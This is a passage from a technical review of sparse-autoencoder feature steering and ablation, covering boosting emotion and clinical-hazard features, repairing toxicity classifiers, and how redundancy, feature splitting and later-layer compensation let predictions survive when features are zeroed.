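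The strength of the features probably matters too. Multiplying an activation by 8 adds seven times its original value. If the logit responds in proportion, the boost adds about 1.9 logits for an average disgust feature and 7.7 for an average surprise feature, seven times what zeroing removes in each case. Doubling a surprise feature would then have about the same effect as multiplying a disgust feature by 5. The response may not be proportional, and Shu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could boost both kinds of feature by the same number of logits and count how many joyful texts the model then labels "surprise".

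The results also suggest that disgust and surprise were hard to predict for different reasons. The evidence for disgust was too weak, so strengthening it helped. The evidence for surprise was already strong, but it also appeared in texts that did not express surprise, and a uniform boost strengthens it there too.

Boosting a feature can lower accuracy even when the feature looks relevant. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three features associated with reasoning, one at a time. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the two largest drops may come from answers that were no longer usable.

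### One learned multiplier per feature

In their last experiment, Shu and colleagues gave every causal feature its own multiplier and left the model's weights alone. If $\mathbf{f}$ holds the activations of the selected features, the edited activations are

$$\mathbf{f}' = \mathbf{s} \odot \mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ holds the multipliers and $\odot$ means that each activation is multiplied by its own entry. They fitted $\mathbf{s}$ by minimising the cross-entropy loss on 400 labelled texts per emotion. They report an average of 251 parameters per model, but that figure covers all 11 combinations of model and SAE. The seven they steered had between 121 and 264, an average of 168.

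The table shows average F1 across the seven models. A few-shot prompt includes worked examples. The EmoEvent and XED datasets were not used in the fitting.

| Test | Plain prompt | Few-shot prompt | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six emotions | 0.603 | 0.656 | 0.699 |
| Disgust only | 0.416 | 0.551 | 0.683 |
| Surprise only | 0.324 | 0.361 | 0.466 |
| EmoEvent | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.463 |
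| XED | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.486 |

The learned multipliers did better than the uniform boost on disgust, and they improved predictions of surprise, which the uniform boost had failed to do. Most multipliers stayed close to 1, though the median was noticeably higher for disgust features and slightly higher for surprise features. The values fell on both sides of 1, so the fitting must have weakened some features and strengthened others, which a uniform boost cannot do. The fitting also adjusted the features for all six emotions together, so it could correct a boost to "surprise" that shifted predictions away from "joy".

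The improvement does not seem to come from a few giveaway words. Shu and colleagues removed test examples containing words or word pairs that strongly predict a label and balanced the rest. With the multipliers unchanged, F1 still rose by 0.08 to 0.13 in every model.

The gain from boosting features depends on how the prompt is worded. On three reworded prompts with the same meaning, the average gain was about 0.05, half the gain on the original prompt. Gemma-3-12B-IT became worse overall, falling from 0.64 to 0.61, and its F1 on joy dropped from 0.86 to 0.74. An operator who fitted multipliers to a guard model would have to test them again after changing the model's instructions.

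Scores on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, but this is limited evidence that boosting does no harm. Emotion features are probably inactive on most science questions, and multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero.

A useful baseline would add a constant to each emotion's logit, fitted on the same labelled texts. If the models simply predict "disgust" too rarely, these six constants might achieve much of the improvement without an SAE.

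### Missed hazards in patients' messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to make a model report clinical hazards it had missed. They gave 400 short patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and asked it whether each contained a hazard and what to do about it. Physicians had identified hazards in 144 of the cases, including drug interactions, severe allergic reactions and suicide risk. The model answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". By that count, the model detected 65 hazards (45%), missed 79, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

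The model's activations separated the cases far better than its written answers did. A linear probe on layer 23 had an AUC of 0.982 on held-out cases. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from this figure and report a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points. The two measures are not directly comparable, because only the detection rate depends on a threshold. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison, with the probe at 96% and the written answers at 70%.

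Some of the remaining gap comes from the scoring program. It recognised "call your doctor" but missed phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the model often used because it was addressing a care coordinator. With a refined list of phrases, the detection rate rises to 73% and the number of hazards counted as missed falls to 39, so about half of the 79 errors the researchers set out to correct may not have been errors.

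The probe's task was also easier than it appears. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physicians' half contains 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages contain 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that distinguished only between these two sources would have an AUC of 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing, so much of the signal probably lies in the choice of words.

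### Clamping the hazard features

For the boosting experiment, Basu and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 14. They found 3,695 features whose average activation differed significantly between hazardous and benign cases. They then clamped the top 20 to either their average level in correctly detected hazards or twice that level while the model wrote its answer.

At both levels, the clamp corrected none of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted none of the 65 correct detections. Clamping random features gave the same result. With samples of this size, the true correction rate could still be as high as 4.6%.

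The researchers also tested edits that do not use an SAE. Two add a direction to the last token's activations, calculated as the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards. One uses layer 22 and the other uses layer 23. Another test used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
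|---|---|---|
| SAE features clamped, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
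| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The layer 23 direction at strength 10 worked best, correcting 24% of the misses and disrupting 6% of the correct detections. At strength 1, the directions did no better than a random one. Some of the changes in the answers may not come from the edits, because the original runs used random sampling while the edited runs always chose the most likely next token. In Steerling-8B, setting hazard concepts to zero worked no better than setting random concepts to zero.

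Even the best result is probably too favourable, because Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on. They also report no results for the 256 benign cases after any edit, so readers cannot tell whether the edit pushed every answer towards "hazard". That would correct misses and protect correct detections, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Why one boost helped and the other did nothing

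Basu and colleagues suggest that the layers after layer 14 compensated for the clamp. This is possible, but they did not measure activations in those layers. Several aspects of the experiment's design could also explain the result.

The researchers chose features that distinguish hazardous cases from benign ones, so the features may already have been active on the hazards the model missed. If they were active at about their usual level, clamping them to that level would have changed very little. Doubling that level should have made a difference, unless the features have little influence on the answer. The emotion study had checked for influence by zeroing each feature first. The hazard study selected features only by their association with hazards, and such features may have no effect on the output, like the top-scoring one in LlavaGuard.

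The researchers ranked features by their activity on the patient's message, but the edit had to change what the model wrote afterwards, and this mismatch may also matter. *CorrSteer* (2025) argues that features chosen from the prompt do not directly capture how a model generates text. It instead selects features whose activity during generation correlates with success, then tests whether boosting them improves the results.

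The SAE was also weak. It was trained on only 62,662 tokens and averaged 1,455 active features per token, compared with fewer than 300 in the much larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. With evidence spread over so many features, 20 of them may carry only a small share of it. Shu and colleagues used SAEs that other groups had released for every layer of the models, and they edited features in many layers at once.

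It is also odd that the clamp had no effect at all, because the researchers rebuilt the layer's activations through the SAE, and reconstruction error alone would normally change at least a few answers. An edit that never reached the model would also leave every answer unchanged. Comparing the activations at layer 15 with and without the clamp would show whether the edit reached the model.

Calibration also differed, with Shu and colleagues fitting each multiplier to labelled examples and Basu and colleagues trying two preset levels. Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, found that steering towards a topic often fails because researchers miss the relevant features or change them by the wrong amount. Setting the strength separately for each model recovered at least 93% of the best achievable improvement in topic scores. Their task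 was generating text about a topic, which is easier to influence gradually than a yes-or-no verdict.

The two studies also scored edits differently. A small rise in one logit can change a choice among six emotions. In the hazard study, an edit counted only if it made a listed phrase appear in or disappear from the answer, so the clamp could have raised the probability of "call 911" without being counted. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would prompt Qwen for a one-word verdict on each patient case, choose features by the effect of zeroing them, and fit a multiplier for each feature on separate cases. If the clamp still failed, compensation would be a stronger explanation.

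### Repairing a classifier that misses harmful text

Before boosting anything, an operator should find out what the relevant features do on the texts the classifier misses. Take a classifier with an insult feature and a logit gap of

$$z = -2 + 6f$$

A comment with $f = 0.2$ has a probability of 0.31, so the classifier passes it as harmless at a threshold of 0.5. Doubling the feature's activation raises the probability to 0.60, and the classifier flags the comment. The same doubling raises the probability of a harmless comment with $f = 0.1$ only from 0.20 to 0.31. With a multiplier of 4, the harmless comment also reaches 0.60, and the classifier wrongly flags it.

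If the feature is off on the missed comment, no multiplier will help, because the activation stays at zero. Clamping the feature at 0.4 would flag the comment, but it would also flag every other comment on which the feature was off. The feature is likely to be off when a classifier trained on open insults is applied to hate speech that contains none, as in ToxiGen. Such a classifier needs new training examples or another feature.

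Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would have caught the comment in this example, just as doubling the feature did. Boosting can do better only when other evidence also affects the score, because it then changes the scores of some texts more than others. An operator should therefore compare boosting with a lower threshold at the same number of false alarms. Fitting multipliers requires labelled examples, so the operator should also test retraining the output layer on those examples. On Civil Comments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining this layer on balanced groups helped more than removing directions.

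Sometimes a model's activations separate harmful from harmless text, but its verdict does not reflect the difference. Reading the signal directly is then more promising than trying to strengthen its effect on the verdict. Basu and colleagues propose using their probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person, and *Qwen-Scope* already uses toxicity features as a detector. A guard model could keep its ordinary verdict and add such a monitor, though this may produce more false alarms.

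Boosting a feature is also a poor way to confirm the result of suppressing it. In LlavaGuard, deleting certain features eliminated the implicit score, but inserting the same features into benign inputs barely raised it. So even if removing a feature makes a classifier miss abuse, boosting that feature alone may not make it catch more.

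## Why a prediction can survive the loss of a feature

If an auditor zeroes a feature and the label stays the same, the classifier may never have used the feature. Or it may have used the feature but reached the same label without it, because other features carried the same evidence, the SAE had divided the concept among several features, or later layers offset the loss. If the label changes, the evidence may still be inside the model, and a small further change could bring it back.

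The evidence for these explanations comes from an aircraft classifier, language models and a toy network, so it shows what could happen in a text-only toxicity classifier but not how often it does.

### Redundancy

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for duplicated information in BERT-base. They treated each entry of the embedding vector and of the 12 layers' output vectors as a neuron, 9,984 in total. They recorded each neuron's activation on about 44,000 tokens, grouped neurons with correlated activations, and kept one random neuron from each group, which removed 85% of the neurons. On average across tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and sentiment analysis, classifiers trained on the remaining neurons were as accurate as classifiers trained on all 9,984.

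Dalvi and colleagues trained new classifiers on the neurons they kept, so their result does not mean that BERT would still work with 85% of its neurons at zero. The grouping was also loose, since neurons with an average correlation of only about 0.3 could be grouped together. Some of the discarded neurons were probably irrelevant to the tasks rather than duplicates. With a much stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers, so an auditor looking for duplicates of a feature should start with its own layer and the adjacent ones.

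Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, zeroed features in a trained classifier that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the last stage before the output, where the network represents each photograph as a grid of 49 positions. Eight features seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each of these features, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and compared the effect of zeroing the feature with that of blurring the area around the patch.

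| Edit | Average fall in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature zeroed at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature zeroed at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Random feature zeroed at all 49 positions | 0.000 | 0% |
| Area around the patch blurred | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Random area blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The features mark areas that matter to the classifier, but no single feature decides a prediction. Suppressing even the most influential of the eight features, which responds to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, lowered the correct logit by only 0.237. Compensation in later layers is unlikely to explain this small drop, because little more than an averaging step and the classification layer comes after the edit. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several features and positions.

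That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot show whether the features duplicate one another or each contribute a little. Sharma chose the eight features because they looked recognisable, not for their effect, and left zeroing groups of features to future work. Redundancy also varies between classifiers. For example, the Jigsaw models each have a single dominant head.

The SAE can affect how redundant the evidence looks. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a probe to recognise actions in videos from SAE features, then zeroed the features with the largest weights without retraining the probe. With a standard SAE, zeroing the top 50 features lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random features had almost no effect. The paper finds that extra training objectives for the SAE concentrate the evidence in fewer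 features. With one such SAE, zeroing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. Some of the redundancy an auditor finds may therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

### Feature splitting

A larger SAE dictionary can split a concept into narrower features. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi et al., 2025) cites an earlier study in which a feature for words starting with the letter L split into one for uppercase and one for lowercase. A feature for insults could similarly split into one for insults about intelligence and one for insults about appearance, and zeroing one would leave the other in place.

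Goyal and colleagues tried to reduce the toxicity of text from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through each model to find the SAE features that responded, and discarded those with irrelevant descriptions. They then had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and scored the continuations with an existing toxicity classifier. Zeroing the features lowered the average score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma.

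Subtracting a fixed multiple of one feature's direction from every token worked better. In GPT-2, the strongest settings brought toxicity close to zero but made nearly all the output incoherent. In Gemma, the toxicity score fell to 0.11 with little loss of fluency.

They tested feature splitting only in Gemma, by comparing SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Subtracting the larger SAE's best single feature left toxicity 0.062 higher, on average, than subtracting the smaller SAE's best one. When they instead subtracted the sum of all the larger SAE's toxic feature directions, the difference shrank to 0.01. They conclude that splitting had weakened the suppression and that recombining the features restored it.

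The recombined edit was probably also stronger. If $k$ directions are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as each one. Goyal and colleagues had between three and eight relevant features per layer, which would make the edit roughly two to three times as large. Larger edits generally reduced toxicity more. Rescaling the sum to the length of a single direction would separate the two effects. The experiment also measures generated text, so it does not show how much splitting would weaken suppression in a classifier.

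Two redundant insult features are both active on the same comment, and either one could support the label. If an insult feature has instead split by topic, each resulting feature may be the only insult feature active on comments about its topic. Zeroing one of them then changes many labels on those comments and none elsewhere, so the effect looks small when averaged over all toxic text.

Having many weak features is not enough to show redundancy. Shu and colleagues grouped the activation patterns of emotion features they had found by zeroing. In some models, the joy features separated into enjoyable experiences, such as singing with friends, and achievements, such as exam results. The sadness features separated less clearly, and most of their groups shared a theme of loss, which is closer to what redundant features would show.

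Splitting can also differ between SAEs of the same size. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the same layer of an image model from different random starting points. One feature in the first SAE may correspond to several in the second, so the paper replaces it with up to eight features, added one at a time to reduce the remaining difference as much as possible. An auditor who repeats a suppression with a second SAE should also allow for several replacement features, because the closest single match may remove only part of what the original feature removed.

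### Compensation in later layers

Redundant features work side by side, and each would contribute the same if the other were absent. Compensation means that a later part of the model contributes something different because of the edit. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the token's vector, so it is possible to calculate how much layer $l$ adds directly to the logit gap, before an edit ($c_l$) and after it ($c'_l$). If the edit removes the contribution of layer $k$, and the final rescaling of the vector stays the same, the gap changes by

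$$\Delta z = -c_k + \sum_{l>k} (c'_l - c_l)$$

When the sum is positive, the later layers have made up for part of the loss.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured these contributions in a language model with 7 billion parameters while it completed factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. Some MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. These changes compensated only partly, and the logit still fell on average. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour when single attention heads were removed in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

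Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of this effect comes from some later components that counteract a signal even in the intact model and do so less when the signal is gone, rather than from a reaction to damage. Suppose an insult feature adds 4 to the toxic logit gap and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the feature supplies, so together they add 2. Zeroing the feature removes both its 4 and the neuron's −2. The gap therefore falls by only 2, which looks like a repair even though no backup has switched on.

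To test this, they asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on its opposite, and measured what later components contributed at each step. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost would contribute the same amount until some point and then more. Instead, the contributions followed a straight line:

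$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is component $r$'s contribution to the verdict, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the signal. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the neurons have their normal value, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 at the opposite statement's value. If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component pushes against the signal, and if it is positive, the component passes the signal on. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. These results come from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers selected components that write words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

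On the same scale, zeroing a neuron can be a larger change than it seems. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false version. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2, which is twice as far below the midpoint as the neuron's value on the false statement.

Shu and colleagues tested how emotion features in successive layers depend on one another. They zeroed an emotion's features in one layer, then set its features in the next layer that had any back to their values from the unedited run. The share of the lost logit that came back is

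$$R = \frac{s(\text{earlier zeroed, later restored}) - s(\text{earlier zeroed})}{s(\text{unedited}) - s(\text{earlier zeroed})}$$

where $s$ is the emotion's logit. Averaged over seven models, recovery ranged from 65% for disgust to 91% for fear. For fear in one Gemma model it was 105%, presumably because the earlier features also lower the fear logit slightly by some other route.

The experiment shows that later features pass on most of what the earlier ones supply, and that a model could recover most of the logit if something else reactivated the later features. The later features are not redundant copies of the earlier ones, because their activations fell when the earlier features went to zero. The model did not repair itself either, since the researchers restored the later activations.

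Early edits often fail to change the answer, possibly because the model can still activate the later features by other routes. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of correct predictions, while zeroing those in the final layers could change around 80%. An edit near the output leaves fewer layers in which other evidence can make up for the loss. The rebound in Qwen3.5 has a different cause, because no layers ran after that edit.

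### Evidence that the output no longer shows

A classifier can also stop reporting a category while the evidence for it remains inside. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a network small enough to trace every contribution. Its input is a list of 16 numbers, each of which is zero 90% of the time. The network compresses them into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs all 16:

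$$\mathbf{h} = E\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \text{ReLU}(U\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

$E$ is the encoder, $U$ the decoder, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one offset, or bias, for each output. With only four hidden numbers for 16 inputs, the inputs have to share directions. In the main experiment, two of them, A and B, have exactly opposite directions. After the network had learned to reconstruct its inputs, Samanta and colleagues trained it to stop reporting B:

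$$L = \text{average of } \left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2 + \hat{x}_B^2\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, including that of B, and the second penalises any output for B. For a true value $t$, the best compromise is an output of $t/17$. Scaling every B output by 1/17 would leave the AUC for detecting B at 0.853, because the order of the scores would not change. Training instead pushed most B outputs below zero, where ReLU sets them all to zero, and the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance.

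With the encoder fixed, restoring B's old bias alone raised the AUC from 0.505 to 0.815 across 100 networks. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the networks then detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Replacing the clipped score with its absolute value made the output larger, but the AUC was 0.159 because the networks responded more strongly to A than to B. An auditor who tries to recover a suppressed category should therefore also test inputs that do not contain it.

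Removing B's direction from the hidden numbers eliminated the evidence for B, leaving an AUC of 0.499, which is about chance. It also removed A, which lies on the same line, and more than doubled A's reconstruction error. A toxicity classifier could have a similar problem if its features for slurs and for mentions of a group overlapped strongly.

When Samanta and colleagues also let the encoder change during suppression, much less remained. The table gives the AUC for detecting B, averaged over 30 networks. The probes take the networks' hidden-layer values as input.

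| Way of recovering B | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Old bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision-tree probe | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision-tree probe, noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

When the encoder is fixed, suppression changes only the output and leaves the evidence of B in the hidden numbers intact. When the encoder is trainable, B's contribution to the hidden numbers shrinks to about a hundredth of its original size. A linear probe then fails to detect B, but a more flexible one still detects it well above chance. Noise at 10% of the typical size of the hidden numbers destroys this remaining trace.

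B's contribution shrank just as much without the penalty on B, when the researchers trained only the other 15 outputs. When they set B to zero in the training inputs, its contribution did not shrink. B is unrelated to the other inputs, so its presence in the shared hidden numbers only interferes with reconstructing those inputs, and training reduces this interference.

Suppression had yet another effect in a version of the network with a smoother function than ReLU. It reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUC stayed at 0.851. Someone who checked only the average scores would conclude that the signal had collapsed, although a lower threshold would restore detection.

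Samanta and colleagues suppressed B by training rather than by zeroing a feature, and they do not claim that large language models behave like their toy network. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed through SAE features can return in language models too.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

To test for redundancy, an auditor can zero features separately and then together. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the falls in the logit gap when features A and B are zeroed one at a time, and $\Delta_{AB}$ the fall when both are. The interaction is

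$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

If two features each add 1.5 to the gap, zeroing either lowers it by 1.5 and zeroing both lowers it by 3, so the interaction is $I = 0$. If each feature instead supplies a signal worth 3 and the classifier uses only the larger signal, zeroing either changes nothing and zeroing both lowers the gap by 3, so $I = 3$. In both cases the label may stay the same after each single edit and change only after the joint one, so the auditor needs the logits to distinguish them. Ahmad and colleagues saw a positive interaction in models with two main neurons, where changing both at low doses affected later components by more than the sum of the separate effects.

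There are too many possible combinations of features to test them all. Shu and colleagues ranked features by their individual effects and zeroed the top $k$ together, for eleven values of $k$ from 1 to 30, until the effect levelled off. This method can miss fully redundant features, because removing any one of them alone has no effect, so they rank near the bottom. Recalculating the ranking after removing the strongest features would reveal some of them.

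Zeroing many features disrupts a model more than zeroing one, so a control has to zero the same number of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), zeroing nine selected features lowered a language model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that it had to infer from examples in the prompt. Zeroing sets of nine other features that fire about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6%.

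Suppressing several features together doesn't show whether they are redundant or result from splitting. To distinguish the two, the auditor can repeat the suppression with a smaller SAE, keeping the edit the same size. If suppressing one feature in the smaller SAE has the same effect as suppressing several in the larger one, splitting is the more likely explanation. Redundancy is more likely if the same effect still requires suppressing several features that fire on the same comments.

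Detecting compensation requires a different edit, in which the auditor zeroes the feature and holds a later layer's contribution at its value from the unedited run. In the example with the insult feature and the opposing neuron, zeroing the feature lowers the score by 2. Also holding the neuron at −2 increases the drop to 4, so the neuron had been offsetting half of it. If holding the later layer makes the drop smaller, as in the emotion experiment, that layer was passing the evidence on. If the drop stays the same, the layer plays no part in the feature's effect.

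Finally, the auditor can train a probe on the activations after the edit to see whether they still separate toxic from harmless text. The probe has to read a layer at or after the edit, since the edit doesn't affect earlier layers. A probe trained before the edit and kept fixed shows whether the evidence is still where it was, while a new one can also find it elsewhere. The toy network shows why a failed linear probe does not prove that the evidence is gone.

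A probe can find information in a classifier that the classifier does not use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons in a multilingual BERT by how much they reveal about grammatical properties such as number and tense. The probe-based rankings were worse than a simple ranking by differences in average activation at identifying neurons the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a design that would suit toxicity classifiers. It zeroes the SAE features a probe relies on, then those to which the model's output is most sensitive, and then an equal number of random ones. If removing the probe's features makes the probe fail but leaves the toxicity label unchanged, the probe relied on evidence the classifier did not need.
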